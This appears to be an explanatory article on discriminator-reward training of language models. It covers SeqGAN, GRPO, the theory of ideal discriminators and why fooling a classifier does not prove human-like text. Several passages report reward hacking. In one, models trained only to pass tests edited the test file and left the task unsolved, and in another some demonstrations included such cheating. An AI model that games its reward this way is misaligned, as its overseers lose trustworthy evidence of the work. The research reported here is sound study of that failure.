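# Training text generators against a discriminator, and why fooling a classifier may not fool people

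## What discriminator-reward training is

Discriminator-reward training is a method for making a language model write text that resembles a given body of text. A second model, the discriminator, estimates how likely it is that a text comes from that body rather than from the language model. This estimate is the reward, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise it.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, applied the method to short stories. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, and about 25,000 writing prompts from Reddit, each with a story that a person had posted in reply. In one version of the experiment the reward for a generated story was simply the probability, as a second model estimated it, that a person had written it. A story with an estimate of 0.8 earned 0.8. Nothing in that reward referred to grammar,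 or to whether anyone would enjoy the story. (The second model worked from short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone, because on the full text it relied heavily on length.)

### One round of the loop

The writing model is called the generator, or the policy in work on reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible next actions. For a language model, the next action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The scoring model is called the discriminator, and the human stories are the reference text. In some experiments, a stronger language model, called the teacher, writes the reference text, and the generator is then called the student.

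A round starts with a prompt, such as one about a lighthouse keeper who receives a letter in her own handwriting. Suppose the generator writes four stories for it, which differ because it picks each token partly at random, and the discriminator scores them 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8. The mean is 0.3, and only the last story scores above it. The training step changes the generator's parameters so that, for that prompt, the token choices in the last story become slightly more probable and those in the other three slightly less. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement-learning method that Damani and colleagues used, gets its name from this comparison within the group.

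The update doesn't specify what made the fourth story score well. It may have had more dialogue, a plainer ending, or fewer adjectives. Over thousands of prompts, any feature that tends to accompany a high score becomes more common in the generator's writing, including features nobody intended to reward.

Next, a training step updates the discriminator to better predict the labels on a batch of human stories, labeled 1, and a batch of the generator's latest stories, the negatives, labeled 0. If the generator has started ending every story with a storm, the discriminator learns to treat storms as evidence that a machine wrote the story. The next round then starts with both models slightly changed. Researchers can also skip this step and keep the same discriminator throughout. That takes less compute, but nothing corrects the discriminator's scores when the generator's stories become unlike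 any the discriminator was trained on.

Damani and colleagues also subtract a KL penalty from the reward. KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Here it compares the generator's token probabilities with those of a fixed starting model, so moving far from that model lowers the reward. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), which used a related reward to make a small model pass for a larger one, explains that without such a penalty, training can change the model so much that it stops being a good language model.

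Some restraint makes sense because the reward is only a stand-in for what the researchers want. Reward hacking means raising the stand-in without achieving the thing itself. Damani and colleagues measured it in an arithmetic task where the model had to return a solution file and an unchanged test file. Models they trained only to pass the test edited the test file and left the puzzle unsolved. The amount of hacking was the gap between the measured reward, which rose, and the true reward, which did not. A discriminator's score can be hacked too. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a student against an unchanging discriminator. After about 300 steps, the student began to produce answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer looked much like the teacher's.

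### Why use a discriminator at all

Some goals come with a scoring formula. A program can be scored by whether it passes its tests, and a machine translation by BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences it shares with a reference translation. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *SeqGAN* that poems and chat have no comparable score, and Damani and colleagues say much the same of readable code and clear explanation. Nobody can write down a formula for how natural a piece of prose is, but there are many examples of natural prose, and a discriminator can learn from them to score new text.

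The usual, simpler way to use the examples is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of each next token in the human-written text. During training the model always continues a person's writing, but in use it continues its own. A small mistake then puts it in a context slightly unlike anything in the training data, where another mistake is more likely, so errors build up over a long text. Yu and colleagues call this exposure bias. In the story experiment, the fine-tuned model's output resembled human stories on the surface but lost coherence and got stuck in repetitive loops. It also won fewer comparisons against human stories than the model did before fine-tuning. A discriminator scores the generator's own text, including its mistakes, so the training signal covers the contexts that the generator's output creates.

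Another option is to reward similarity to the text that a person actually wrote for the prompt. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, object that the same person in the same situation could have said many different things, so a similarity reward penalizes good replies for differing from the recorded one. They trained models to write a particular chat or Reddit user's next message, using either a similarity reward or an authorship reward. For the authorship reward, an LLM judge (a large language model prompted to compare or grade texts) saw the real reply beside the generated one and rated which of them the user had written. Training for similarity brought the content closer to the real replies but did not significantly improve how human the replies looked to a separate LLM judge. The results with human participants were less clear. In the Reddit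 comparisons, participants mistook the similarity-trained model's replies for the real ones in 52 percent of pairs, against 50 percent for the model trained with the authorship reward. The argument against similarity is therefore sound in principle, but the practical advantage of the authorship reward probably depends on the setting.

The discriminator's training signal also creates a weakness: any statistical difference between the two sources will lower its error, whether the difference is in length, formatting or style.

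### Where the idea comes from

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the two-model game in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), working mainly with images. They compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, each improving in response to the other. They also proved that, with unlimited model capacity, the game has a single solution, in which the generator reproduces the distribution of the real data and the discriminator gives every sample a probability of one half of being real.

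This scheme did not work for text at first. An image generator can use the discriminator's error to make a pixel slightly darker, but a text generator can't change the word "pen" by a small amount. In 2016, Yu and colleagues solved this by treating the discriminator's probability as a reinforcement-learning reward, which needs only a score for the finished text. The same year, *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) used a discriminator to train a learner that had expert demonstrations but no reward signal. The learner came to prefer actions that the discriminator classed as the expert's. The paper's nine tasks were all control problems, from balancing a pole on a cart to moving a simulated humanoid, and none involved text. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) names the paper as the best-known work of its kind.

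The early text systems were hard to train, and *Neural Text Generation* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways they failed. If the discriminator became much stronger than the generator, every generated text scored close to zero and the generator had nothing to learn from. In other cases, the generator settled on a narrow range of high-scoring texts, often short ones. At the time, most leading applied text generators still learned by plain next-token prediction. Discriminator training returned with large language models in November 2025, when Chi and colleagues trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat from its written answers alone. In 2026, Wang and colleagues applied it to simulated users, and Damani and colleagues applied it to stories and bug fixes. In the experiments in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal*, also from 2026, the teacher itself acts as discriminator.

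### A discriminator and a preference reward model

The loop closely resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chat assistants. In RLHF, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Researchers train a reward model to predict those marks, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher.

Chi and colleagues' discriminator even has the same loss function as an RLHF reward model. For a teacher's answer *y* and a student's answer *y′* to the same prompt, the loss is

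−log σ(D(*y*) − D(*y′*)),

where D is the score and σ is a function that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is small when *y* scores well above *y′*. In RLHF, *y* is the answer that people preferred and *y′* the one they turned down. For the discriminator, *y* is whatever the teacher wrote and *y′* whatever the student wrote, and nobody needs to have read either.

The researchers know where each text came from, so they can label new texts in every round without asking people to judge them. Keeping a preference model up to date requires new human judgments, and RLHF projects typically train the reward model once and then freeze it.

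The two scores also treat improvement differently. If the student writes a clearer answer than the teacher's, a good preference model should score it higher. A discriminator instead learns that this kind of clarity is a sign of the student, and the next training step lowers the answer's score. The generator therefore gets no lasting reward for surpassing its reference text in any way the discriminator can detect, and it is rewarded for copying the text's faults. If the human stories contain comma splices and the generated ones do not, adding comma splices raises the reward.

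Wang and colleagues built a version of this ceiling into their reward. Their judge sees a real user's reply and a generated one, and rates which looks like the real one on a scale from 1 (the real reply) to 7 (the generated reply). They count every rating above 5 as a 5 because they consider a reply that looks much more human than an actual human's a likely sign of reward hacking, which they had seen in preliminary runs.

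Whether a model is a discriminator depends on where its training labels came from. The name can mislead, since Chi and colleagues call their discriminator an "on-policy reward model".

### Three questions about one text

A classifier, an LLM judge or a person judging a text may be deciding who wrote it, whether it is better than another text, or whether it is correct. A discriminator judges who wrote it. Deciding which text is better is a matter of preference, regardless of who wrote them. Correctness often needs no judge because a verifier can check it, for instance by running a program's unit tests. The three judgments often agree, so it is easy to treat evidence about one as evidence about another.

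In bug fixing, a model can learn to produce correct code without learning to edit as a person would, or the reverse. Damani and colleagues gave models faulty programs from programming contests and told them to correct the code without rewriting it from scratch. A model rewarded only for passing the tests learned to rewrite the programs anyway. Its fixes were often correct but did not look like human patches, which usually change a few tokens. Supervised fine-tuning produced small, human-looking edits that frequently left the program broken. Training on the discriminator's score alone also kept the edits small and did not improve accuracy. Damani and colleagues' explanation is that the size of an edit is plain to see in the examples, while correctness is only implicit. That seems right, and it suggests that a discriminator will learn to detect correctness only where wrong answers also look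 different from right ones.

A generated story can do comparatively well when judged on quality but badly when judged on whether a human wrote it. One training method rewarded the generator when an LLM judge preferred its story to the human one. Stories from this method won more comparisons than those from any other, though still well under half. They were also the least like human stories in the features the study measured. More than half had an ominous tone, against about a tenth of the human ones, and some 30 percent were overwritten, a fault almost absent from the other methods' output.

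*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* compared three rewards for training a 1.5-billion-parameter student model to answer test questions in four subjects. The first was based on a teacher model's judgment of whether it had written the answer itself, the second on its judgment of whether the answer was correct, and the third came from a verifier. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher, the authorship reward alone raised accuracy on unseen questions by 5.4 to 13.0 percentage points, depending on the subject, because the teacher tended to classify correct answers as its own.

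With GPT-5 Mini as teacher, the share of school mathematics answers that the teacher identified as its own rose from 84.9 to 88.0 percent, while measured accuracy fell from 55.7 to 33.1 percent. Mathematics was the only subject in which the two measures diverged. This was a single run, and at least part of the fall in accuracy was due to notation. The student had started to write its final answers in a mathematical typesetting format that the automatic checker does not accept, so an answer with the right number could pass as the teacher's work and still be marked wrong.

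## What a fooled discriminator proves and what it leaves open

A discriminator's score compares how often a text appears in the reference source with how often the generator writes it. A discriminator with unlimited capacity and data would make this comparison exactly, and Goodfellow and colleagues derived the formula for its score. A real discriminator only approximates that formula, so a generator can fool it with text that readers would recognize as machine-made.

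### The ideal score

Fix a prompt, and write ρ(*y*) for the probability that the reference source produces the text *y*, and π(*y*) for the probability that the generator does. Half of the discriminator's training texts come from each source. Its usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log D(*y*) for a reference text and −log(1 − D(*y*)) for a generated one, so a confident mistake costs much more than a hesitant one. On average, and leaving out a factor of one half, a particular text *y* contributes

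−ρ(*y*) log D(*y*) − π(*y*) log(1 − D(*y*)).

With unlimited capacity, the discriminator can give every text its own score, so each contribution can be as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to D(*y*) to zero gives ρ(*y*)/D(*y*) = π(*y*)/(1 − D(*y*)), and therefore

D∗(*y*) = ρ(*y*) / (ρ(*y*) + π(*y*)).

An ideal discriminator gives a story a score of 0.75 if people are three times as likely as the generator to write it, and 0.1 if the generator is nine times as likely as people to write it. The score depends on this ratio and not on quality, so a clumsy story that only people write scores 1. When the generator matches the reference source exactly, every text scores 0.5.

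*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues) uses a pairwise loss that leads to nearly the same result. It is called the Bradley–Terry loss, after a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. In that model, every item has a score *r*, and one item beats another with probability σ(*d*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is its score minus the other's. A difference of 0 means even odds, and a difference of 2 means an 88 percent chance of winning. The loss is the negative logarithm of the model's probability that the reference text beats the generated one.

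Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, work out the ideal score for this loss. Take any two texts, A and B. The discriminator meets A as the reference text and B as the generated one with probability ρ(A)π(B), and the other way round with probability ρ(B)π(A). The loss is lowest when the predicted chance that A beats B equals the actual share of these meetings in which A is the reference text. That happens when

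*r*(A) − *r*(B) = log[ρ(A)/π(A)] − log[ρ(B)/π(B)].

The same condition holds for every pair, so the ideal score is

*r*∗(*y*) = log[ρ(*y*)/π(*y*)] + *c*,

where *c* can differ between prompts but is the same for all texts written for one prompt. The constant is arbitrary because the loss contains only differences between scores. This means that nobody can compare a score of 3 on one prompt with a score of 1 on another. It does no harm in GRPO, which subtracts the mean score of the answers to the same prompt. Apart from the constant, *r*∗ is the log-odds of D∗, so both losses teach the discriminator the same thing.

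In Ma and colleagues' example, a teacher gives answer A 80 percent of the time and answer B 20 percent, and the student does the reverse. The ideal score for A is then higher than the score for B by log 16, or about 2.77. If the student learns to match the teacher, the gap shrinks to zero, even though A is as good an answer as before. The score of a fixed text therefore changes whenever the generator does. It also changes when older generated texts are kept among the negative examples.

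### The best that any judge can do

Suppose a judge sees one text, and a coin toss decides whether it is a reference text or a generated one. The total variation distance (TV) between the two sources limits how often the judge can be right about which it is. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, defines TV as the largest difference in any event's probability between the two sources. An event here is any yes-or-no property of a text, such as whether it ends with a storm or appears on some arbitrary list. TV is 0 when the sources are identical and 1 when no text could come from both.

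Whatever its method, a judge divides all possible texts into a set S that it calls reference text and the rest. It is right about a reference text with probability ρ(S) and right about a generated text with probability 1 − π(S). Its accuracy is therefore

½ρ(S) + ½(1 − π(S)) = ½ + ½(ρ(S) − π(S)) ≤ ½ + ½TV.

A judge reaches this limit by putting into S exactly those texts that the reference source is more likely to produce. In the example with answers A and B, TV is 0.6, and the best judge is right 80 percent of the time. With a TV of 0.1 the best judge manages 55 percent. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) prove the same relation in an appendix to *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*. (A footnote in the main text drops the factor of one half from the definition of TV; the appendix has it right.)

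The limit applies to any judge, whether a person, a classifier or a language model, including those not yet built. If the generator's distribution is identical to the reference distribution, TV is 0 and no judge can do better than guessing. We could then also answer the other two questions about a text, because the generated texts would be correct as often as the reference texts and equally well liked.

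The setup gives the judge only a single text, and that limit matters. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, point out that someone who suspects a social media account of being a bot can read many of its posts. If the posts are independent, the TV between two collections approaches 1 as the collections grow, provided the sources differ at all. Suppose 55 percent of a generator's stories have an ominous tone, against 45 percent of human stories, and nothing else separates them. The best judge of a single story is right 55 percent of the time. Given 101 stories from one source, a judge who goes by the majority tone is right about 84 percent of the time. A generator whose individual texts are hard to detect can therefore still be detected from a few months of posts.

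Seeing a reference text and a generated text side by side can also help. Chakraborty and colleagues restate an upper limit of ½ + TV − TV²/2 on the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen pair correctly, where TV is the total variation distance. When TV is 0.1, the limit is 59.5 percent, so accuracy on pairs and accuracy on single texts are not interchangeable.

### Why the inference does not run backward

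Researchers can't directly observe the total variation distance (TV) between the two sources, but they can measure a discriminator's accuracy. The ideal discriminator's accuracy is exactly ½ + ½TV, so if it is right about half the time, the sources are close. When a real discriminator scores 50 percent, it has found no difference with its capacity, training data and inputs, and another judge may still find one.

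The inputs alone can be enough to break the inference. Imagine these two sources:

| Kind of text | Share of human texts | Share of generated texts |
|---|---|---|
| Short and coherent | 50% | 0% |
| Long and coherent | 50% | 0% |
| Short and incoherent | 0% | 50% |
| Long and incoherent | 0% | 50% |

If a discriminator receives only the length of a text, and half the texts from each source are short, its ideal score is one half for every text and its accuracy is 50 percent. More data or a larger network would not help. Anyone who reads the texts can tell the sources apart 100 percent of the time. The TV between the two sources is 1, but the TV between their lengths is 0, and only the second number limits this discriminator. It would also be useless as a source of reward, because every text in a GRPO group would score the same, all the advantages would be zero, and training would never push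 the generator toward coherence.

Damani and colleagues imposed a much milder restriction by giving their discriminator short descriptions of stories. The ideal score is then ρ(*z*)/(ρ(*z*) + π(*z*)), where *z* is the description, so two stories with the same description get the same score even if their sentences are very different. Hashimoto and colleagues state the general rule that the lowest error rate a judge can reach from a limited set of features is never below the lowest it could reach from the full text. A low error rate can therefore show that a generator is poor, but a high one "cannot certify that it is good".

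A discriminator that reads every word still has limited capacity. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved that a generator can reduce its discriminator to guessing while the generated and real distributions remain arbitrarily far apart by any of the standard measures. A review, *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), summarizes the reason: a network with *p* parameters can't tell a rich distribution from one that contains only about *p*/ε² different items, where ε is the advantage over guessing that it is allowed. Leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors, a discriminator with a million parameters and an ε of 0.1 could fail to detect that the generator never produces anything outside a fixed list of 100 million stories.

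Arora and colleagues also show that, given enough samples, roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, a result on the training texts carries over to the full distributions. If no discriminator of a given size can separate the samples, then none of that size can separate the distributions by much either. This condition covers every discriminator of that size, including the best one. In practice, however, a researcher trains only one network, and it may have settled on a poor solution that a second attempt would have improved.

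Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) give a reason to doubt that a much larger discriminator would close the gap in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*. Their argument uses pseudorandom generators, which are cryptographic procedures that stretch a short random string into a longer one. A pseudorandom generator that turns 100 random bits into 200 can produce at most 2^100 of the 2^200 possible strings, a tiny fraction, yet cryptographers believe that no practical test can tell its output from true randomness. Chen and colleagues build a small neural network on this principle. Its output is far from the target distribution, but no discriminator of practical size can detect the difference, even with unlimited samples. ("Practical" means that the discriminator's size, depth and sensitivity to its input grow only polynomially.) The proof assumes that pseudorandom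 generators of a certain simple kind exist, which is widely believed but unproven. They also trained an ordinary network to detect the output of one candidate generator, and it could not.

These theorems show what can happen, and they concern vectors of numbers, not stories. They don't show that ordinary training would lead a language model to such a distribution, and training is unlikely to produce by accident a generator that uses cryptography to avoid detection. For text, a 50 percent score is more often wrongly taken as proof of a match with human writing for ordinary reasons, such as a discriminator that never saw the relevant feature or never learned to use it.

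Even the more encouraging theorems cover only limited classes of discriminators. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) argues that if a language model's next-token loss is low enough, no recurrent network (a network that reads one token at a time) below a certain size can distinguish the model's text from the training text over a window of *k* tokens. A larger discriminator, or one that reads past the window, might still succeed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, notes that a small distance under a restricted class of discriminators can mean either that the distributions are close or that the class is too weak to detect the difference.

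### Differences that readers miss

A generator can also fool people without fooling a classifier. Suppose every generated story is coherent and well written, but 40 percent of them end with a storm, against 10 percent of human stories. A classifier trained on thousands of stories from both sources learns to use this difference and can reach 65 percent accuracy from it alone. Someone who reads a single story has no reason to find a storm suspicious. Readers have a fair idea of what people write, but they don't know what this generator writes too often or never writes.

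Hashimoto and colleagues measured such a blind spot in a model that writes news headlines. They asked 20 crowdworkers to rate how typical each headline was, using 100 written by journalists and 100 by the model. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the two sources apart, first from the ratings alone and then from the ratings together with the probability the model gave each headline. Their score is twice the classifier's error rate, so 1 means the classifier can only guess and 0 means it is always right.

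The model picked each word at random according to its probabilities. With those probabilities unchanged, the score was 0.58 from the ratings alone and 0.53 from both features. The researchers then lowered the temperature, which makes likely words even more likely. The score from the ratings alone rose to 0.92, close to guessing, while the score from both features fell to 0.26, an accuracy of 87 percent. The headlines became more acceptable to people but much easier to identify statistically, because the model had stopped producing the less predictable ones. For example, when the Buffalo Bills football team dismissed its president, a journalist wrote that the team had shaken up its "front office", a phrase the model almost never produced. The model's blander headline got the same typicality rating as the journalist's, 4.3.

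This is strong evidence that people overlook missing variety, but the crowdworkers rated how typical each headline was and did not guess who had written it. The classifier also had the model's own probabilities, which an outside detector usually lacks and would have to approximate from samples.

### What follows for win rates

A win rate is the share of paired comparisons in which the generated text beats a reference text, with ties counted as half. A perfect imitator has a win rate of exactly 50 percent with any judge, because both texts are independent draws from the same distribution and so neither is more likely to win.

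A true win rate of 60 percent therefore proves that the generator differs from its reference text. Rearranging the limit for pairs shows that, for a win rate *w* above one half, TV must be at least 1 − √(2(1 − *w*)), which is about 0.11 for 60 percent and 0.23 for 70 percent. The measured rate also contains noise, so a perfect imitator could easily score from 43 to 57 percent over 200 comparisons.

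When the judge is the discriminator, a fooling rate above one half also exposes a fault in the discriminator. An ideal discriminator can't do worse than chance, since a judge that is usually wrong would improve by reversing its answers. In one of Ma and colleagues' runs, a co-trained discriminator ranked 89 percent of pairs correctly on average over 748 updates, but only 41 percent at its lowest point, when the student's answers outscored the teacher's in about 59 percent of pairs. Since the student's answers can't be more like the teacher's than the teacher's own, they had probably changed in a way that the discriminator had not yet learned to mark down.

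A rate of exactly 50 percent doesn't prove success either, because a discriminator that uses only length would produce the same rate for pure nonsense that matched real text in length.

The same symmetry applies when the judge decides which text is better. Damani and colleagues note that human stories have a win rate of 0.5 against human stories "by construction", and a perfect imitator of those stories would have the same win rate. Imitation can raise a weak generator's win rate toward 0.5, but not above it. Writing ten stories and keeping the best would raise it above 0.5, but picking the best requires judging quality rather than authorship. In practice, the win rate can stay far below 0.5. In the story experiment, training on the discriminator's score alone barely raised it, while adding a reward for stories that an LLM judge preferred raised it from 2 to 22 percent.

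A generator that perfectly imitates its reference text matches that text in quality, so researchers can improve the output by choosing better references. Damani and colleagues kept only Reddit stories that other users had scored highly, so votes about quality had already shaped the human examples used to train their discriminator. Hashimoto and colleagues likewise allow the reference distribution to consist of experts' work. A perfect imitator also reproduces the faults in its examples at their original rate. In the arithmetic task where a model could cheat by editing the test file, 10 percent of the demonstrations included cheating, so a generator that matched them perfectly would cheat in 10 percent of its answers.

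## How a discriminator's score becomes a training update

A discriminator gives each text a single score, and only once the text is finished. Training has to turn that score into small changes to the generator's parameters. Ordinary calculus is enough to compute these changes for images but not for text, and the methods that get around this have side effects.

### Why gradients stop at a sampled word

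Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which uses the chain rule to work out how a small change to each parameter would change the final score. In a language model, a random draw comes between the parameters and the score. The model might give "letter" a probability of 0.31 and "envelope" 0.30, then pick a word at random according to these probabilities. If a parameter change raises the 0.31 to 0.3101, the same random number will almost always pick the same word, and the score won't change. Occasionally the draw flips to another word and the score jumps. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so backpropagation can't determine how to adjust the parameters.

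The average score over many draws does change smoothly, because the probabilities do. Write π(*y*) for the generator's probability of the text *y* and R(*y*) for the text's score. The average score is

J = Σ π(*y*) R(*y*),

summed over all possible texts. The generator's parameters affect only π(*y*), so the gradient is ∇J = Σ R(*y*) ∇π(*y*), where ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to all the parameters. Nobody can sum over every possible text. But ∇π(*y*) equals π(*y*) ∇log π(*y*), and substituting this gives

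∇J = Σ π(*y*) R(*y*) ∇log π(*y*).

This is an average over texts that the generator writes, so a sample of them is enough to estimate it. Each training step generates a text, scores it, and shifts the generator's parameters in the direction that makes the text more probable, by an amount proportional to the score. Ronald Williams published this rule in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, and it is the simplest policy-gradient method. It doesn't differentiate the discriminator, so the scores could also come from a person.

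Suppose the generator's only decision is whether to end a story with a storm, and it chooses the storm half the time. The discriminator scores storm endings 0.8 and calm endings 0.2. A parameter θ sets the probability of a storm to σ(θ), so at one half, ∇log π is 0.5 for a storm and −0.5 for a calm ending. REINFORCE then estimates the gradient as 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 after a storm and 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.1 after a calm ending. The average is 0.15, which is the true slope of J. But the individual estimates are poor. The second has the wrong sign because any positive score makes the sampled text more probable, even if the text is bad.

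Subtracting a baseline from the score reduces this noise. With a baseline of 0.5, the average score, the two estimates become 0.3 × 0.5 and (−0.3) × (−0.5), which both equal 0.15. Real texts involve hundreds of decisions and their estimates never match this exactly, but a baseline still helps. It doesn't bias the result as long as it doesn't depend on the text it is applied to, because ∇log π averages to zero. SeqGAN and newer methods differ largely in what they subtract and at what level.

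Another way around the random draw is to replace it with a smooth approximation (the "Gumbel-softmax" trick) so that backpropagation works. When Lu and colleagues tested systems of this kind in 2018, the output was seldom readable and very repetitive.

### SeqGAN step by step

SeqGAN, which Yu and colleagues built in 2016, combines REINFORCE with a discriminator. Its generator is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and its discriminator is a convolutional network, which scans a text for short patterns of words. Training goes as follows:

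1. Train the generator on the reference text by next-token prediction. This is maximum-likelihood estimation (MLE).
2. Generate texts with it, and train the discriminator to tell them from reference text.
3. Generate a new text, estimate how good each of its tokens was, and update the generator with REINFORCE.
4. After a set number of these updates, generate as many fresh negatives as there are reference texts, and train the discriminator on both.
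5. Go back to step 3, and repeat until training settles.

The estimate in step 3 needs some work, because the discriminator scores only finished texts. A text that breaks off after "The keeper opened the" would look machine-made simply because it breaks off. SeqGAN therefore lets the generator finish the text *N* times from that point, scores all the completions, and takes the mean:

Q(tokens so far, next token) = (1/*N*) Σ D(completion).

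The discriminator scores only complete texts, so Q for an earlier token is the average score of several completions. The last token needs no completion, and its Q is the discriminator's score of the text. If the completions after "The keeper opened the letter" average 0.45 and those after "The keeper opened the storm" average 0.05, "letter" gets nine times the weight of "storm" in the update. Yu and colleagues compare the procedure to chess or Go, where a player may give something up now for a better position later.

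These Monte Carlo completions require a lot of computation. With 16 at each position before the last, a 20-token text takes 304 extra completions, and a 400-token story would take 6,384.

### How Yu and colleagues tested it

The main test used artificial data. Yu and colleagues gave an LSTM random weights, called it the oracle, and sampled 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens from it as the reference text. Because the source was a known model, they could calculate the probability of any generated sequence under it. They scored each generator by the average negative log-probability of 100,000 generated sequences, where lower is better. Random tokens scored 10.31, an MLE model 9.04, a model trained with REINFORCE to raise BLEU 8.95, and SeqGAN 8.74.

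SeqGAN was also trained on 16,394 Chinese quatrains. Seventy experts on Chinese poetry then judged 60 poems, 20 each by people, SeqGAN and the MLE model. A poem got one point each time an expert took it for human work. The MLE poems averaged 0.42, SeqGAN's 0.54 and the real ones 0.60. Because even real poems scored only 0.60, SeqGAN's 0.54 is closer to the practical ceiling than it looks. SeqGAN also beat MLE on Barack Obama's speeches and on folk tunes, but those tests used only automatic measures.

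Neither the oracle test nor the experts' judgments could detect a loss of variety. A generator that always wrote the oracle's single most probable sequence would get the lowest, and therefore best, score on the oracle test, and the experts assessed each poem separately.

### The temperature sweeps

In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) took an ordinary MLE model and, without further training, lowered its temperature, the number that divides the raw token scores before they become probabilities. On the oracle test, where lower scores are better, the model scored 9.40 at the normal temperature of 1, 5.50 at 0.4 and 4.58 at 0.001. The best adversarial system in their comparison had a published score of 6.91. But at 0.001, the MLE model wrote practically the same sequence every time.

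A fair comparison therefore has to measure quality and diversity together. On a plot of quality against diversity, a model at a fixed temperature is a single point. If model A has better quality and model B more diversity, we can't tell from the two points which is better, since A may be running at a lower effective temperature. Caccia and colleagues sampled from each model at many temperatures, which gave each a curve instead of a point. One model is better than another if its curve shows higher quality at every level of diversity.

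BLEU against real sentences is one measure of the quality of generated news sentences. Self-BLEU, the overlap among the generated sentences, is one measure of their diversity. The table combines figures from Caccia and colleagues with the MLE result at temperature 1 from Lu and colleagues' earlier benchmark on the same news dataset. LeakGAN is a successor to SeqGAN.

| Source of sentences | BLEU-5 (higher is better) | Self-BLEU-5 (lower is more varied) |
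|---|---|---|
| Real sentences | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| MLE, temperature 1 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| MLE, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

MLE at temperature 1 beats SeqGAN in both columns. LeakGAN looks far better than MLE at temperature 1 on BLEU alone, but MLE at temperature 0.8 beats LeakGAN in both columns.

Caccia and colleagues found that maximum likelihood estimation (MLE) outperformed every adversarial system they trained with reinforcement learning, at every level of diversity. The closest method, which didn't use reinforcement learning, matched MLE on the oracle data but did worse on real text. The researchers acknowledge that BLEU is a poor guide to quality. When they set an MLE model's temperature so that its BLEU matched that of real text, the sentences lacked overall coherence. They therefore repeated the comparison with metrics based on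 language models, and the result held. They also built an improved version of SeqGAN and searched 300 configurations of it, six times as many as for MLE.

Their explanation is that adversarial training lowers the generator's entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are. In their runs, entropy fell sharply as soon as the adversarial phase began. This affects a quality score much as lowering the temperature does, so papers that compared a new system with MLE at temperature 1 credited the discriminator with an improvement that a decoding setting can produce without adversarial training. An ideal discriminator would have prevented the drop in entropy, because its score falls for any text that the generator writes too often, but the discriminators in these experiments did not.

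The result also weakened the case for adversarial training. Exposure bias was expected to hurt MLE most on long text, but MLE outperformed adversarial training there too. Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias did less damage than the difficulty of adversarial training.

### What pretrained generators changed

The early generators learned the language from the task's own data. In Lu and colleagues' benchmark, every adversarial system started from random parameters and pretrained on at most 200,000 sentences with a vocabulary of 5,700 words. The generator that Damani and colleagues used for stories could already write a coherent story before the first update. Reinforcement learning then only has to change how the generator writes, and the discriminator can meaningfully compare a group of its stories.

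Generators used to stay close to the pretrained model only when the training settings happened to keep them there. Caccia and colleagues' best adversarial runs used long pretraining and the smallest learning rate, which suggests that they did well because adversarial training changed the model little. The objective now includes a KL penalty that discourages moving away from the pretrained model.

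The tasks also differ. The 2018 comparison tested models on writing sentences without a prompt, where a model that can produce only a few sentences has failed. A chat assistant that gives one good answer per question may not need much variety. The 2018 defeat is therefore weak evidence about whether discriminator training works with today's models. The methodological objection still applies, however. If a trained generator beats its starting model at one temperature, it may only have shifted toward safer, less varied output. Testing the starting model across a range of temperatures would show whether this explains the gain.

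### The GRPO objective

Most of the recent experiments use GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it as a version of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that needs less computation. PPO was then the usual method for training chat models. It gets its baseline from a second network, the value model, which predicts the final reward from the text so far and is typically about as large as the generator. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's mean score as the baseline.

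For each prompt, the current generator, temporarily frozen as π_old, writes a group of *G* texts. The discriminator gives them scores *r*₁ to *r*_G, and the advantage of text *i* is

Aᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Every token of text *i* gets this same advantage. The training step then adjusts the generator to raise

J = average of (1/*G*) Σᵢ (1/|*y*ᵢ|) Σₜ { min[*w*ᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(*w*ᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ] − β KLᵢₜ }.

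The outer average is over prompts and groups, |*y*ᵢ| is the number of tokens in text *i*, and *t* indexes those tokens. The ratio *w*ᵢₜ is the token's probability under the generator being updated, divided by its probability under π_old. At the start of an update, all the ratios are 1 and the gradient of *w*ᵢₜ Aᵢ is Aᵢ ∇log π, as in REINFORCE with a baseline.

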